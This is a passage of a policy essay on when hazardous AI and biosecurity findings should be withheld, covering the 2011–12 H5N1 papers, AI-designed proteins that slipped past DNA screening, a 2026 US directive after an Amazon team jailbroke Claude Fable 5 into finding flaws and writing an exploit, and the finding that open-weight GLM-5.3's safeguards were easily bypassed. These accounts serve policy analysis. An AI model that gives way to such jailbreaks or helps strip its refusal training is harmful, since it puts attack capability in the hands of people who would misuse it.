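A nuclear weapon requires scarce material as well as a design, so secrecy has never been the only safeguard. The student John Aristotle Phillips, for example, had a bomb design but no plutonium. A government that loses a weapon secret can still guard the material, watch for enrichment plants and restrict equipment sales.

Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison works fairly well for training the most capable models, which takes huge numbers of specialised chips, but badly for copying an existing model. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights needs only enough computers to run the model, and they can rent those. A jailbreak requires even less hardware, since someone can send it from an ordinary laptop to a model on somebody else's servers.

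The physical barrier to copying a model also falls over time. The Brown students used about $50,000 worth of computing to copy the full GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same size for about $672. The price of bomb material has not fallen nearly as fast. A government that classified AI research would therefore have to monitor many more people each year to protect the same secret.

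Keeping the secret would also be harder. Mark and Scher give the example of Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who leaked top secret documents in 2023. The documents circulated in Discord chat rooms before the FBI arrested him. A few pages of code or a file of weights can spread the same way.

Secrecy is more valuable for some AI findings than for nuclear ones because they take few other resources to use, but it is also less likely to last. A criminal who obtained a practical attack on a common cipher might be able to use it within an afternoon on rented computers, whereas a government that obtained Morland's article in 1979 would still have needed years and a large industry to build a hydrogen bomb.

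## Who decides what counts as hazardous?

Under the Atomic Energy Act, officials at the Department of Energy decide which nuclear information stays secret. No American law clearly gives anyone that job for AI research, so the decision usually falls to whoever made the finding. Scientific committees, journals and governments can then advise against publication or, in some cases, stop it.

### Developers

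Because a developer has the model, the full test results and the staff who did the work, it usually knows more than anyone else about its own finding, but it knows less about what other people could do with it. It cannot see what a foreign intelligence agency has already discovered, and its engineers may not know which step of a biological project is holding attackers back.

An AI company has commercial reasons both to publish its research and to withhold it. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review of how other fields handle dangerous information, that publishing helps a company attract investors and talented researchers. Withholding keeps an advantage from rivals. By 2023 Anthropic had said that it rarely published work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Almost any useful training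 method could count as hazardous by that standard, and not publishing the method also kept it from competitors.

Outsiders often cannot tell who inside a company makes the decision. Anthropic published two long statements about its dispute with the US government in June 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They describe how the company set its filters, which outside groups tested them and what it would share with officials. Neither names a person or committee that approves withholding information. Anthropic wrote them to explain a dispute over access, so the omission proves little about its internal rules. Still, a researcher who disagrees with a redaction could not use them to find out whom to contact.

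Wasil and colleagues recommend that each company set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with members from its safety and security teams. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before the company published a finding or shared a model. The company would store withheld findings in a private repository and record the date of each one. Gregory Breit's committee similarly promised physicists in 1940 that their withheld papers would eventually appear with the original date.

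With an internal review board, the team that wants credit for the work would no longer decide what to withhold. But the board's members would all be employees, so it would not protect the public from a company that exaggerates a hazard to keep a commercial secret. Governments can sometimes stop a company from releasing a model, but outsiders can rarely make a company publish what it wants to withhold.

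### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists have more experience than AI researchers of letting outsiders judge what is hazardous. In the autumn of 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1 to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Both men's teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals.

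The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review both papers. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (National Academies, 2013) collects the official statements from the dispute. The board unanimously recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its members called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors in December, but it was not binding. The journals delayed publication, and in January the researchers paused this kind of work for 60 days.

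In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including some of those directly involved and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and concluded that redaction would not work. The methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could easily guess what was missing. Health laboratories in many countries would also need the details to recognise dangerous strains, but nobody had a system for choosing who should receive them, sending them securely and keeping them confidential. The participants preferred full publication, after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the work to the public.

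The American board met again on March 29 and 30. By then the authors had revised their papers, and the board members also heard unpublished data and a classified briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

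The twelve members in the majority thought Fouchier's mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six in the minority thought the altered virus did spread this way and appeared to cause disease as severe as the original strain, so the paper could soon help someone misuse the research.

They also disagreed about the benefits of publishing. The majority expected knowledge of the mutations to help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines, and feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding health information. The minority answered that existing surveillance could not spot such a virus before it spread. They added that viruses in nature might evolve differently, so looking too hard for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important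 ones.

All 18 voting members could read the same papers and hear the same briefing, so expertise and access to secret information did not settle the matter. The second meeting was still useful. In December, the board had wanted to redact both papers, but three months later no member wanted to redact Kawaoka's. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that he thought the members had come to understand the work's value for public health. A committee that never hears from the authors could easily misjudge a paper. But authors want to publish, so the committee also needs someone who can challenge their account.

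Members of such a committee gain little from either publishing or withholding a paper, but most people would probably blame them more for an attack that used a published method than for a vaccine that arrived late. Editors, by contrast, have an incentive to publish, because important papers bring a journal readers and prestige. *Nature*'s editor said he was delighted by the March vote and would publish Kawaoka's paper as soon as any legal issues were resolved.

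The American board could only advise, and the US health secretary accepted its recommendations on April 20. The Dutch government claimed more power over Fouchier, who worked in the Netherlands, and required him to get an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*. A presentation published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, says the American debate had surprised the government, and Dutch officials saw the licence as their only tool. A Dutch government spokesman said the American advice would carry weight but the Netherlands would decide for itself, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*.

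Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, risking up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He then applied under protest, and *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (CIDRAP, 2012) reported on April 27 that the government had granted the licence.

Fouchier applied for an export licence and received it, but his employer went to court to challenge the idea that a scientist needs one to publish. A district court sided with the government in 2013. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence, so there was nothing left to decide. As in the *Progressive* case, the government had delayed publication, and no higher court ruled on whether it had the right to.

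### AI-designed proteins

Participants at the WHO meeting rejected managed access for the flu papers because it would take too long to set up, but they thought biologists might need it one day. The American board also called for such a system. In 2025, one was finally applied to a prominent paper.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used AI to write alternative genetic codes for the poison ricin. Companies that make DNA to order check each order against known dangerous sequences. The researchers sent these codes to four such companies, and nearly all of the potentially harmful ones passed, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. That October, Horvitz's team took a paper on this to a workshop, where the biosecurity lead of the National Security Council, which advises the president, told them they probably should not distribute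 it.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues continued the work and published it in *Science* two years later, in 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. By then they had generated more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and tested them on four commercial screening systems, which missed some, according to heise online's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*.

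Anyone can read the paper, but not all of the data and methods behind it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a system of access tiers that the researchers designed and run with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiers for software too in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), with stricter access for riskier tools. NTI argues that managed access also makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool after they receive it.

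Managed access suited the protein paper better than it would have suited the flu papers. The people who build and run DNA screening most needed the protein paper's details, and they are a fairly small group that is easy to identify. The flu data had to reach public health laboratories all over the world. One weakness of the arrangement is that the authors designed the rules for access to their own work. Involving an outside organisation reduces that problem, particularly if it can overrule the authors on individual requests.

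The hazard may also have been smaller than the number of variants suggests, because a sequence can pass screening and still make a protein that does nothing. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with harmless proteins and found that AI tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. This weakens the case for keeping the data restricted, though the tools will probably improve. The tests took a lot of time, money and technical skill, so people will often have to decide whether to publish without results like these.

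### The June 2026 order and directive

Governments have information that companies and scientists do not, such as intelligence about what hostile states can already do. Officials who test several companies' models can also compare them. But a government has its own uses for dangerous knowledge, and it may want to avoid embarrassment or put pressure on a company.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made the NSA director the main judge of which models are dangerous enough for special treatment. The director consults other officials and uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the government can help choose the trusted partners who receive it after an official review of up to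 30 days. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days for the review.

Participation is voluntary. The section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval before anyone develops, publishes or releases a model. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can refuse to take part but cannot appeal under the order.

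*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, contrasts the American process with the European Union's. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but a published law sets out its powers. Nobody outside the American process can see its criteria. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of cyber abilities could show attackers what to aim for. It is harder to see why the government could not publish a general description of the threshold, or the number of models above it.

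Ten days after the order, the government showed it could also act without a company's consent. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted users. On June 12, it received a Commerce Department directive barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The order's promise about licensing did not prevent this, because it limited only what officials could do under that section and not the Commerce Department's existing powers over exports.

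The letter gave no details. Anthropic later explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The jailbreak would therefore have been minor on Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks.

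Anthropic had strong reasons to play down the problem. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to go public after investors valued it at $965 billion, and that the threat of another shutdown could interfere with those plans. But Anthropic's claim is specific enough for others to test by giving the same task to the other models.

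The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests for help with code more often. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials changed their minds because of the filter or because they accepted that the jailbreak had never mattered much. In public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests.

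No court or independent reviewer overruled the directive. Anthropic complied, objected in public and negotiated. It also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and show them its misuse reports before publication. RUSI warns that without shared standards, each company has to bargain with the government alone. Anthropic's position was especially weak because the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year.

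Anthropic wants Congress to let officials block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June directive may have been clear about what it prohibited, but it met none of the other standards.

### The NSA and unreleased models

The government may stop models more often than the public record shows. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret system of regulation.

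VandeHei names neither the models nor the people who told him about them. "Pulled back" could refer partly to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose suspension was public. The claim that models were "rejected" is more important, because the June order gives nobody the power to reject a model. If the report is right, either companies have been accepting refusals they could legally ignore, or officials have used another power they have not disclosed.

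VandeHei approves of the NSA's role, arguing that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models and handle a sudden encryption crisis. That is a good reason to involve the agency, but it does not make the NSA a neutral judge of what others should know. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it has its own interest in research such as the cryptographic work that the administration reportedly asked companies to pause.

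The president can overrule the NSA, Congress can change the agency's powers, and a company can sue. But members of Congress and journalists cannot object to a decision they don't know about, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to quietly delay a model than sue.

### The unilateralist's curse and the lone veto

Several groups often have the same finding, and any of them can publish it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the resulting problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Suppose five groups have discovered the same method of attack, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group thinks carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. With ten groups, that chance rises to about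 65%.

In this example, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, even if nobody is reckless or malicious. That group is also the one most likely to have underestimated the danger. This happened in a mild form with GPT-2, when two students published their copy although most other groups kept theirs private.

Requiring every party's approval creates the reverse problem. Suppose the finding would do more good than harm, five parties must all approve its publication, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. Fouchier's paper faced a similar risk in April 2012. The American board and the US health secretary had accepted publication, and WHO's participants preferred it, but a Dutch minister could still have stopped the paper. In June 2026 one department took Fable 5 away from users everywhere, although British and American government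 testers had helped examine its safeguards before release.

The rule for combining judgements therefore matters as much as who makes them. The table assumes five groups that make mistakes independently, each with a 10% chance of error in either direction.

| Rule | Chance of publishing something that should stay secret | Chance of withholding something that should be public |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
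| Any one group can block | 0.001% | 41% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Majority voting looks far better than either alternative when groups make mistakes independently, but real groups do not. If all five rely on the same flawed estimate of the danger, they will tend to be wrong together, and the majority's error rate rises towards 10%. Anthropic and OpenAI also found their cryptographic weaknesses separately. Another laboratory with the same result might not know there was anyone to consult, and asking around would spread the secret.

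Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that a group in this position should give weight to what the others would decide, even if it could act alone. Connor Leahy did roughly this when he withheld his copy of GPT-2 while still believing most of his own arguments for release. A group could also demand stronger evidence before publishing. In the five-group example, each group would have to cut its own chance of wrongly publishing to about 2% to bring the overall risk back down to 10%. But this would also make each group more likely to withhold something useful.

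Wasil and colleagues give a reason to accept that drawback. They think decision-makers who are very unsure should take into account that publication is irreversible, whereas withheld information can still be published later. The argument is sound for the information itself, but delay can do damage that later publication does not undo, which is why WHO's participants treated the flu data as urgent. If a dangerous strain had appeared while the mutations were secret, a paper published the following year would have come too late to help detect it.

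### A formal procedure for deciding

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University sets out a detailed procedure for these decisions in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. He fears that researchers will otherwise use "infohazard", short for information hazard, as an excuse to hide whatever they like.

Each restriction would go before a committee that includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the subject involved proprietary knowledge, a company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team, but it would still need a named external reviewer for any research claimed to reduce a catastrophic risk. For research that will be used to justify releasing a model or making policy, Navaie wants a permanent body with recorded minutes, similar to the boards that review medical experiments on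 people.

The members would sign a form covering the five points Navaie requires for any restriction: the possible misuse, the likely harm, the alternatives, the level of disclosure and when to reconsider. The level of disclosure can be full publication, redaction, controlled access or delayed release.

A public log would list each restriction, the kinds of material it covers, how much the committee has disclosed, when the committee will next review the restriction, and who signed it. The material itself would stay secret. Anyone could challenge a restriction as too broad, poorly supported, or past its review date, or challenge the committee as not independent enough. A new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then review the challenge.

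The June directive would have failed most of these requirements. A named official, Lutnick, signed it, but he did not say who might misuse Fable 5 or how, and Anthropic's only recourse was to negotiate with the government that had issued it. Most decisions inside companies would probably do no better, though outsiders see too few of them to be sure.

Navaie's procedure does not give the committee a voting rule, so it is unclear whether a restriction fails if one member refuses to sign. As the five-group example shows, the choice of rule could greatly change how often the committee makes each kind of mistake. The procedure also does not specify who chooses the second committee. A company that picked both committees could select people who tend to agree with it.

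The public log could also create an attention hazard. If it had listed "a method of attacking a widely used cipher", rival governments would have learned in October what they learned in December. Named signatories could become targets for spies because they know the secret. For the most sensitive findings, the committee could describe the withheld material more broadly or delay the entry for a fixed period, as long as somebody outside the company could confirm that the entry existed.

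### What the procedure would cost

Navaie acknowledges the costs of documentation, outside checking and coordination, but does not estimate them. A rough calculation suggests that the committee itself would take little staff time. If three members each spend two days reading and half a day in discussion, one decision takes seven and a half days of work. A company that withheld 50 items a year would need 375 days of work, or fewer than two full-time staff. Each successful demand for a second review would add about a week of work.

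The bird flu papers took much more effort. WHO's 22 participants met for two days in February 2012, and the 18 voting members of the American board met for two days in March, a total of 80 person-days in meetings about two papers. This excludes the board's first review, everyone's preparation and the Dutch licence. More than four months passed between the American advice to redact and the decision in the Netherlands.

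Checking a finding could take more work than judging whether it is hazardous. Two researchers spent about 40 working days in total checking Anthropic's attack on seven rounds of AES. A committee that skips the check may restrict a result that is wrong. To check, it needs people with rare skills, many of whom work for competitors or foreign universities. Every additional reader also makes a leak more likely.

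Companies would therefore want to save the full procedure for important decisions, but Navaie requires a committee for every restriction, and only the committee's formality increases with the stakes. A lighter process for routine redactions would be more practical. For example, a standing committee could approve a general rule for removing pathogen names from sample questions and meet again only when someone wanted an exception or contested the rule.

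The larger obstacle is competition. Navaie recognises that a company that adopts the procedure alone accepts delays and outside criticism that its rivals avoid. He suggests that journals and conferences make his standards a condition of acceptance, that funders pay for independent checks, and that regulators write similar requirements into their rules. A conference could easily demand a signed log entry from anyone who submits a paper with missing details. But Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings on a company website, so only a regulator or a large customer could have asked them for a log entry.

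## When does withholding reduce harm?

A committee deciding whether to restrict a finding needs some way to predict how attackers and defenders would use it. Shevlane and Dafoe proposed one in 2020, when researchers were still arguing about GPT-2. They asked whether a publication would help people who want to cause harm more than people trying to prevent it. They left out the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a finding could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

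### Who gains from a publication

How much attackers gain from a published paper depends partly on whether they would get the information anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing about it from other attackers. It also depends on whether they can use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a laboratory and years of practice.

Publication most helps attackers of moderate ability, who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". A spy agency may already have the finding, and a petty criminal may not understand it. Publishing ready-to-run code widens the zone to include people with little skill, and publishing a rare scientific insight widens it to include experts, because even they might never have thought of it.

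Defenders gain from publication if they did not already know about the problem and can act on it, which requires a solution that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He had no simple and complete remedy to offer except giving up master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some nuclear research is even less useful to defenders, since a centrifuge design that helps one country build a bomb does not help its neighbour build better shelters.

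### Patching software and patching society

Shevlane and Dafoe thought disclosure often made software safer, because makers can patch flaws quickly and attackers would probably find many of them anyway. They expected disclosure to protect people less in AI, because AI misuse would often exploit social habits instead of code. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. A program might detect fake voices, but it would have to listen to private calls and would flag some genuine voices. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make people less safe in a significant share of cases.

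By 2026, many of the AI abilities that worried developers involved software, which defenders can patch. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, more than were reported from all sources in any month of 2025. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, then got access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that software makers can now get ahead of attackers permanently.

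Models help attackers too, partly because a fix shows where the flaw was. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built eight working attacks. It built eight more from 21 patches for the core of Windows, even though the source code is not public. People who have not yet installed a fix are exposed to such attacks, so Mozilla ordinarily waits several months after a fix before publishing the detailed bug report, as its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains.

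A few days of exposure can be enough for an attacker to turn a published security fix into a working exploit. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, studied fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet shipped to users. The model broke into all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each, and its quickest attempt took 12 hours. An attacker could have used these exploits to steal files from anyone who visited a malicious website. However, the whole project cost more than $100,000, and similar attacks on Chrome failed.

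Developers are advised to keep fixes private until they can ship them. Waiting until then does users very little harm, because they could not have installed the fix any sooner, but it makes the fix harder for outside programmers to check.

Shevlane and Dafoe's caution therefore still makes sense for models, though less so for individual flaws. When someone publishes a flaw, the maker learns exactly what to repair. Publishing a model that finds flaws gives everyone the same tool, and defenders then have to search every program they depend on before an attacker finds a flaw in any of them.

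### A formula for withholding

A simple formula captures most of this reasoning:

**Benefit of withholding = (harm prevented per month × months of delay) − harm caused by leaving defenders uninformed**

The delay lasts until others find the same thing or defenders remove the danger, whichever comes first. All figures in this table are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Invented case | Harm prevented per month | Months of delay | Harm from uninformed defenders | Benefit of withholding |
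|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, company tells nobody | 2 | 2 | 15 | −11 |
| Software flaw, company tells only the maker | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Biological method | 5 | 36 | 40 | 140 |
| Biological method that others find sooner | 5 | 6 | 40 | −10 |
| Biological method, good vaccine possible | 5 | 36 | 200 | −20 |

Suppose a company finds a flaw in hospital software. If it published the flaw today, criminals would do $2 million of damage a month for the two months it would take the maker's fix to reach most hospitals. Telling nobody prevents that $4 million of damage, but criminals eventually find the flaw themselves and exploit it unnoticed, which costs hospitals $15 million. Telling only the maker also prevents the $4 million of damage, but the secrecy costs hospitals about $1 million because some would have disconnected the software if they had known about the flaw.

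Whether withholding the details of a flaw reduces harm depends on whether the maker of the flawed system hears about it. Once the fix is in wide use, secrecy prevents little further harm, and the company withholding the details should publish them.

The biological method makes a virus more dangerous. Publishing it would add $5 million of expected harm a month, which reflects a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. If the method is withheld, health officials will be unprepared when a hostile group finds it independently, and this adds $40 million of harm whenever the discovery happens. Withholding is clearly worthwhile if the discovery takes 36 months, breaks even at eight months, and does more harm than good at six.

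Withholding also does much more harm if officials could have used the information to prepare a good vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example of a virus with no vaccine. With a virus like that, officials would lose less by not having the information, so the case for secrecy would be stronger.

The monthly harm is the hardest figure to estimate, because an expert could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about the chance of an attack that has never happened. If the monthly harm were $0.5 million instead of $5 million, 36 months of secrecy would prevent only $18 million of harm, and the benefit would fall to −$22 million.

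The formula also treats the harm to defenders as a single sum, but sometimes that harm grows every month the details are withheld. For example, health laboratories cannot watch for a dangerous strain if they do not know its mutations. A longer delay then increases both the harm prevented and the harm caused, so withholding reduces harm only if it prevents more each month than it causes.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish a finding should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They should leave out an argument researchers often make, that publishing is safe because another group will soon publish the finding anyway. Suppose five laboratories have the same finding, and each expects one of the others to publish within a month. Each concludes that withholding would delay publication by only a month, so all five publish, although together they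 could have kept the finding secret for a year.

This is good advice for a few laboratories that could all follow the same rule. It is less useful when some developers reject the rule, because the others' restraint cannot then produce the longer delay. In that case, a developer should use the shorter delay in the formula.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

If a finding came from an advanced model, others may be able to repeat it once they have an equally capable model. One way to estimate when that will happen is to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

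Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared overall scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each leading open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar comparison with its own index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report the group's separate estimate for cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute also tested cyber abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

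| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Overall, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Overall, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
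| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The lag changes from day to day. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. A developer that starts to withhold a finding just before such a release could lose its advantage well before the average lag has passed.

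Open-weight models may be catching up in cybersecurity. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and a narrower one in 2026. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and models, so Epoch AI's later estimate does not show that the gap has widened again. Epoch AI also warns that some of its cyber scores rest on only a few tests.

The choice of test can affect a model's measured lag more than the date does. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on cyber tasks. It beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark, CyberGym, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so it had no lag on that test. The larger gap on private tests suggests that some open-weight developers may have trained for the public ones.

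Developers can also lengthen a lag on purpose. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing its weights. The model's overall lag of three months may therefore understate how far behind it is at hacking.

Fewer people have studied the lag in biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the nonprofit SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks SaferAI gave it.

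Most of these lags are shorter than the eight months at which withholding the invented biological method breaks even, but they are a poor estimate of how long it would take someone else to make the same discovery. It could take longer, because the lags start when a closed model goes on sale, and its developer may have used it privately for months by then. Somebody would also have to ask a capable open-weight model the right question, and a biologist would have to check the answer in a laboratory. But it could also take less time, because a rival company with an equally good closed model could make the same discovery the next day.

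### Rediscovery and theft

Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, as one would expect from Shafi Goldwasser's argument against slowing research. Several groups copied GPT-2 within months. In both cases, more than one developer soon had the finding.

Rediscovery seems especially common with software flaws. Researchers without Mythos could already find many of the same bugs it did, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The security company Aisle said its AI tools had outperformed Mythos in several tests. A developer that withholds a software flaw should assume that others will find it soon. An unusual mathematical idea can be expected to take longer, though the two companies' results show that even these may be rediscovered quickly.

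Theft can end the delay that withholding creates, even if no one rediscovers the withheld details. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 described the company's security as in line with the second of five levels drawn up by the research organisation RAND, the fifth of which is meant to stop the world's best attackers.

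Undetected theft of a withheld finding is worse than public rediscovery, because the developer may keep defenders uninformed for months while attackers already have the finding. If a university publishes the same finding, the developer knows it is no longer secret and can tell defenders everything.

Competitors can also learn from a model without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese developers of relying on it. The Chinese commentator 佘 disputes this in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), pointing out that Moonshot improved its model even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. Moonshot attributes the progress of the earlier Kimi K3 to its own design changes. One better model is weak evidence either way, since Moonshot could have collected answers earlier. If distillation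 matters, selling access to a model lets competitors catch up sooner, even when the developer publishes nothing about how it works.

### Did restricting Mythos Preview help?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Less than five months after that limited release, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks on its own. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165.

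Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in showing that its own safeguards are better. But AISI likewise says that people who have a model's weights can often easily remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

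*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that open-weight models had made restricting Mythos irrelevant. That would be true if the restriction had been meant to last, but AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The 10,000 vulnerabilities support this view, although a flaw still has to be fixed after it is found.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubted that the restriction had prevented much harm. More than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence that anything had changed, and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed in October. Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in a second essay, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted he was nervous about it. He noted that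 someone with a working browser attack still has to get people to visit the right website.

Lambert's comparison is useful because GLM-5.3 shows what happened when anyone could download a model almost as capable as Mythos. But defenders had spent the months before that release using Mythos to find flaws. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before most of that work was done, so the quiet in September doesn't show that an April leak would have done little harm.

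### Announcing that a secret exists

Revealing that a method exists can help others find it sooner, even if the developer keeps the method itself secret. Most searches for a new attack fail, and people give up on them because they do not know whether there is anything to find.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a team could spend $1 million looking for a weakness in a cipher. It thinks there is a 10% chance that a weakness exists, and a 50% chance of finding it if it does. Its chance of success is therefore 5%, so it would expect to pay for 20 such searches, or $20 million, per success. If a trustworthy company announces that a weakness exists, the team's chance of success rises to 50% and the expected cost falls to $2 million.

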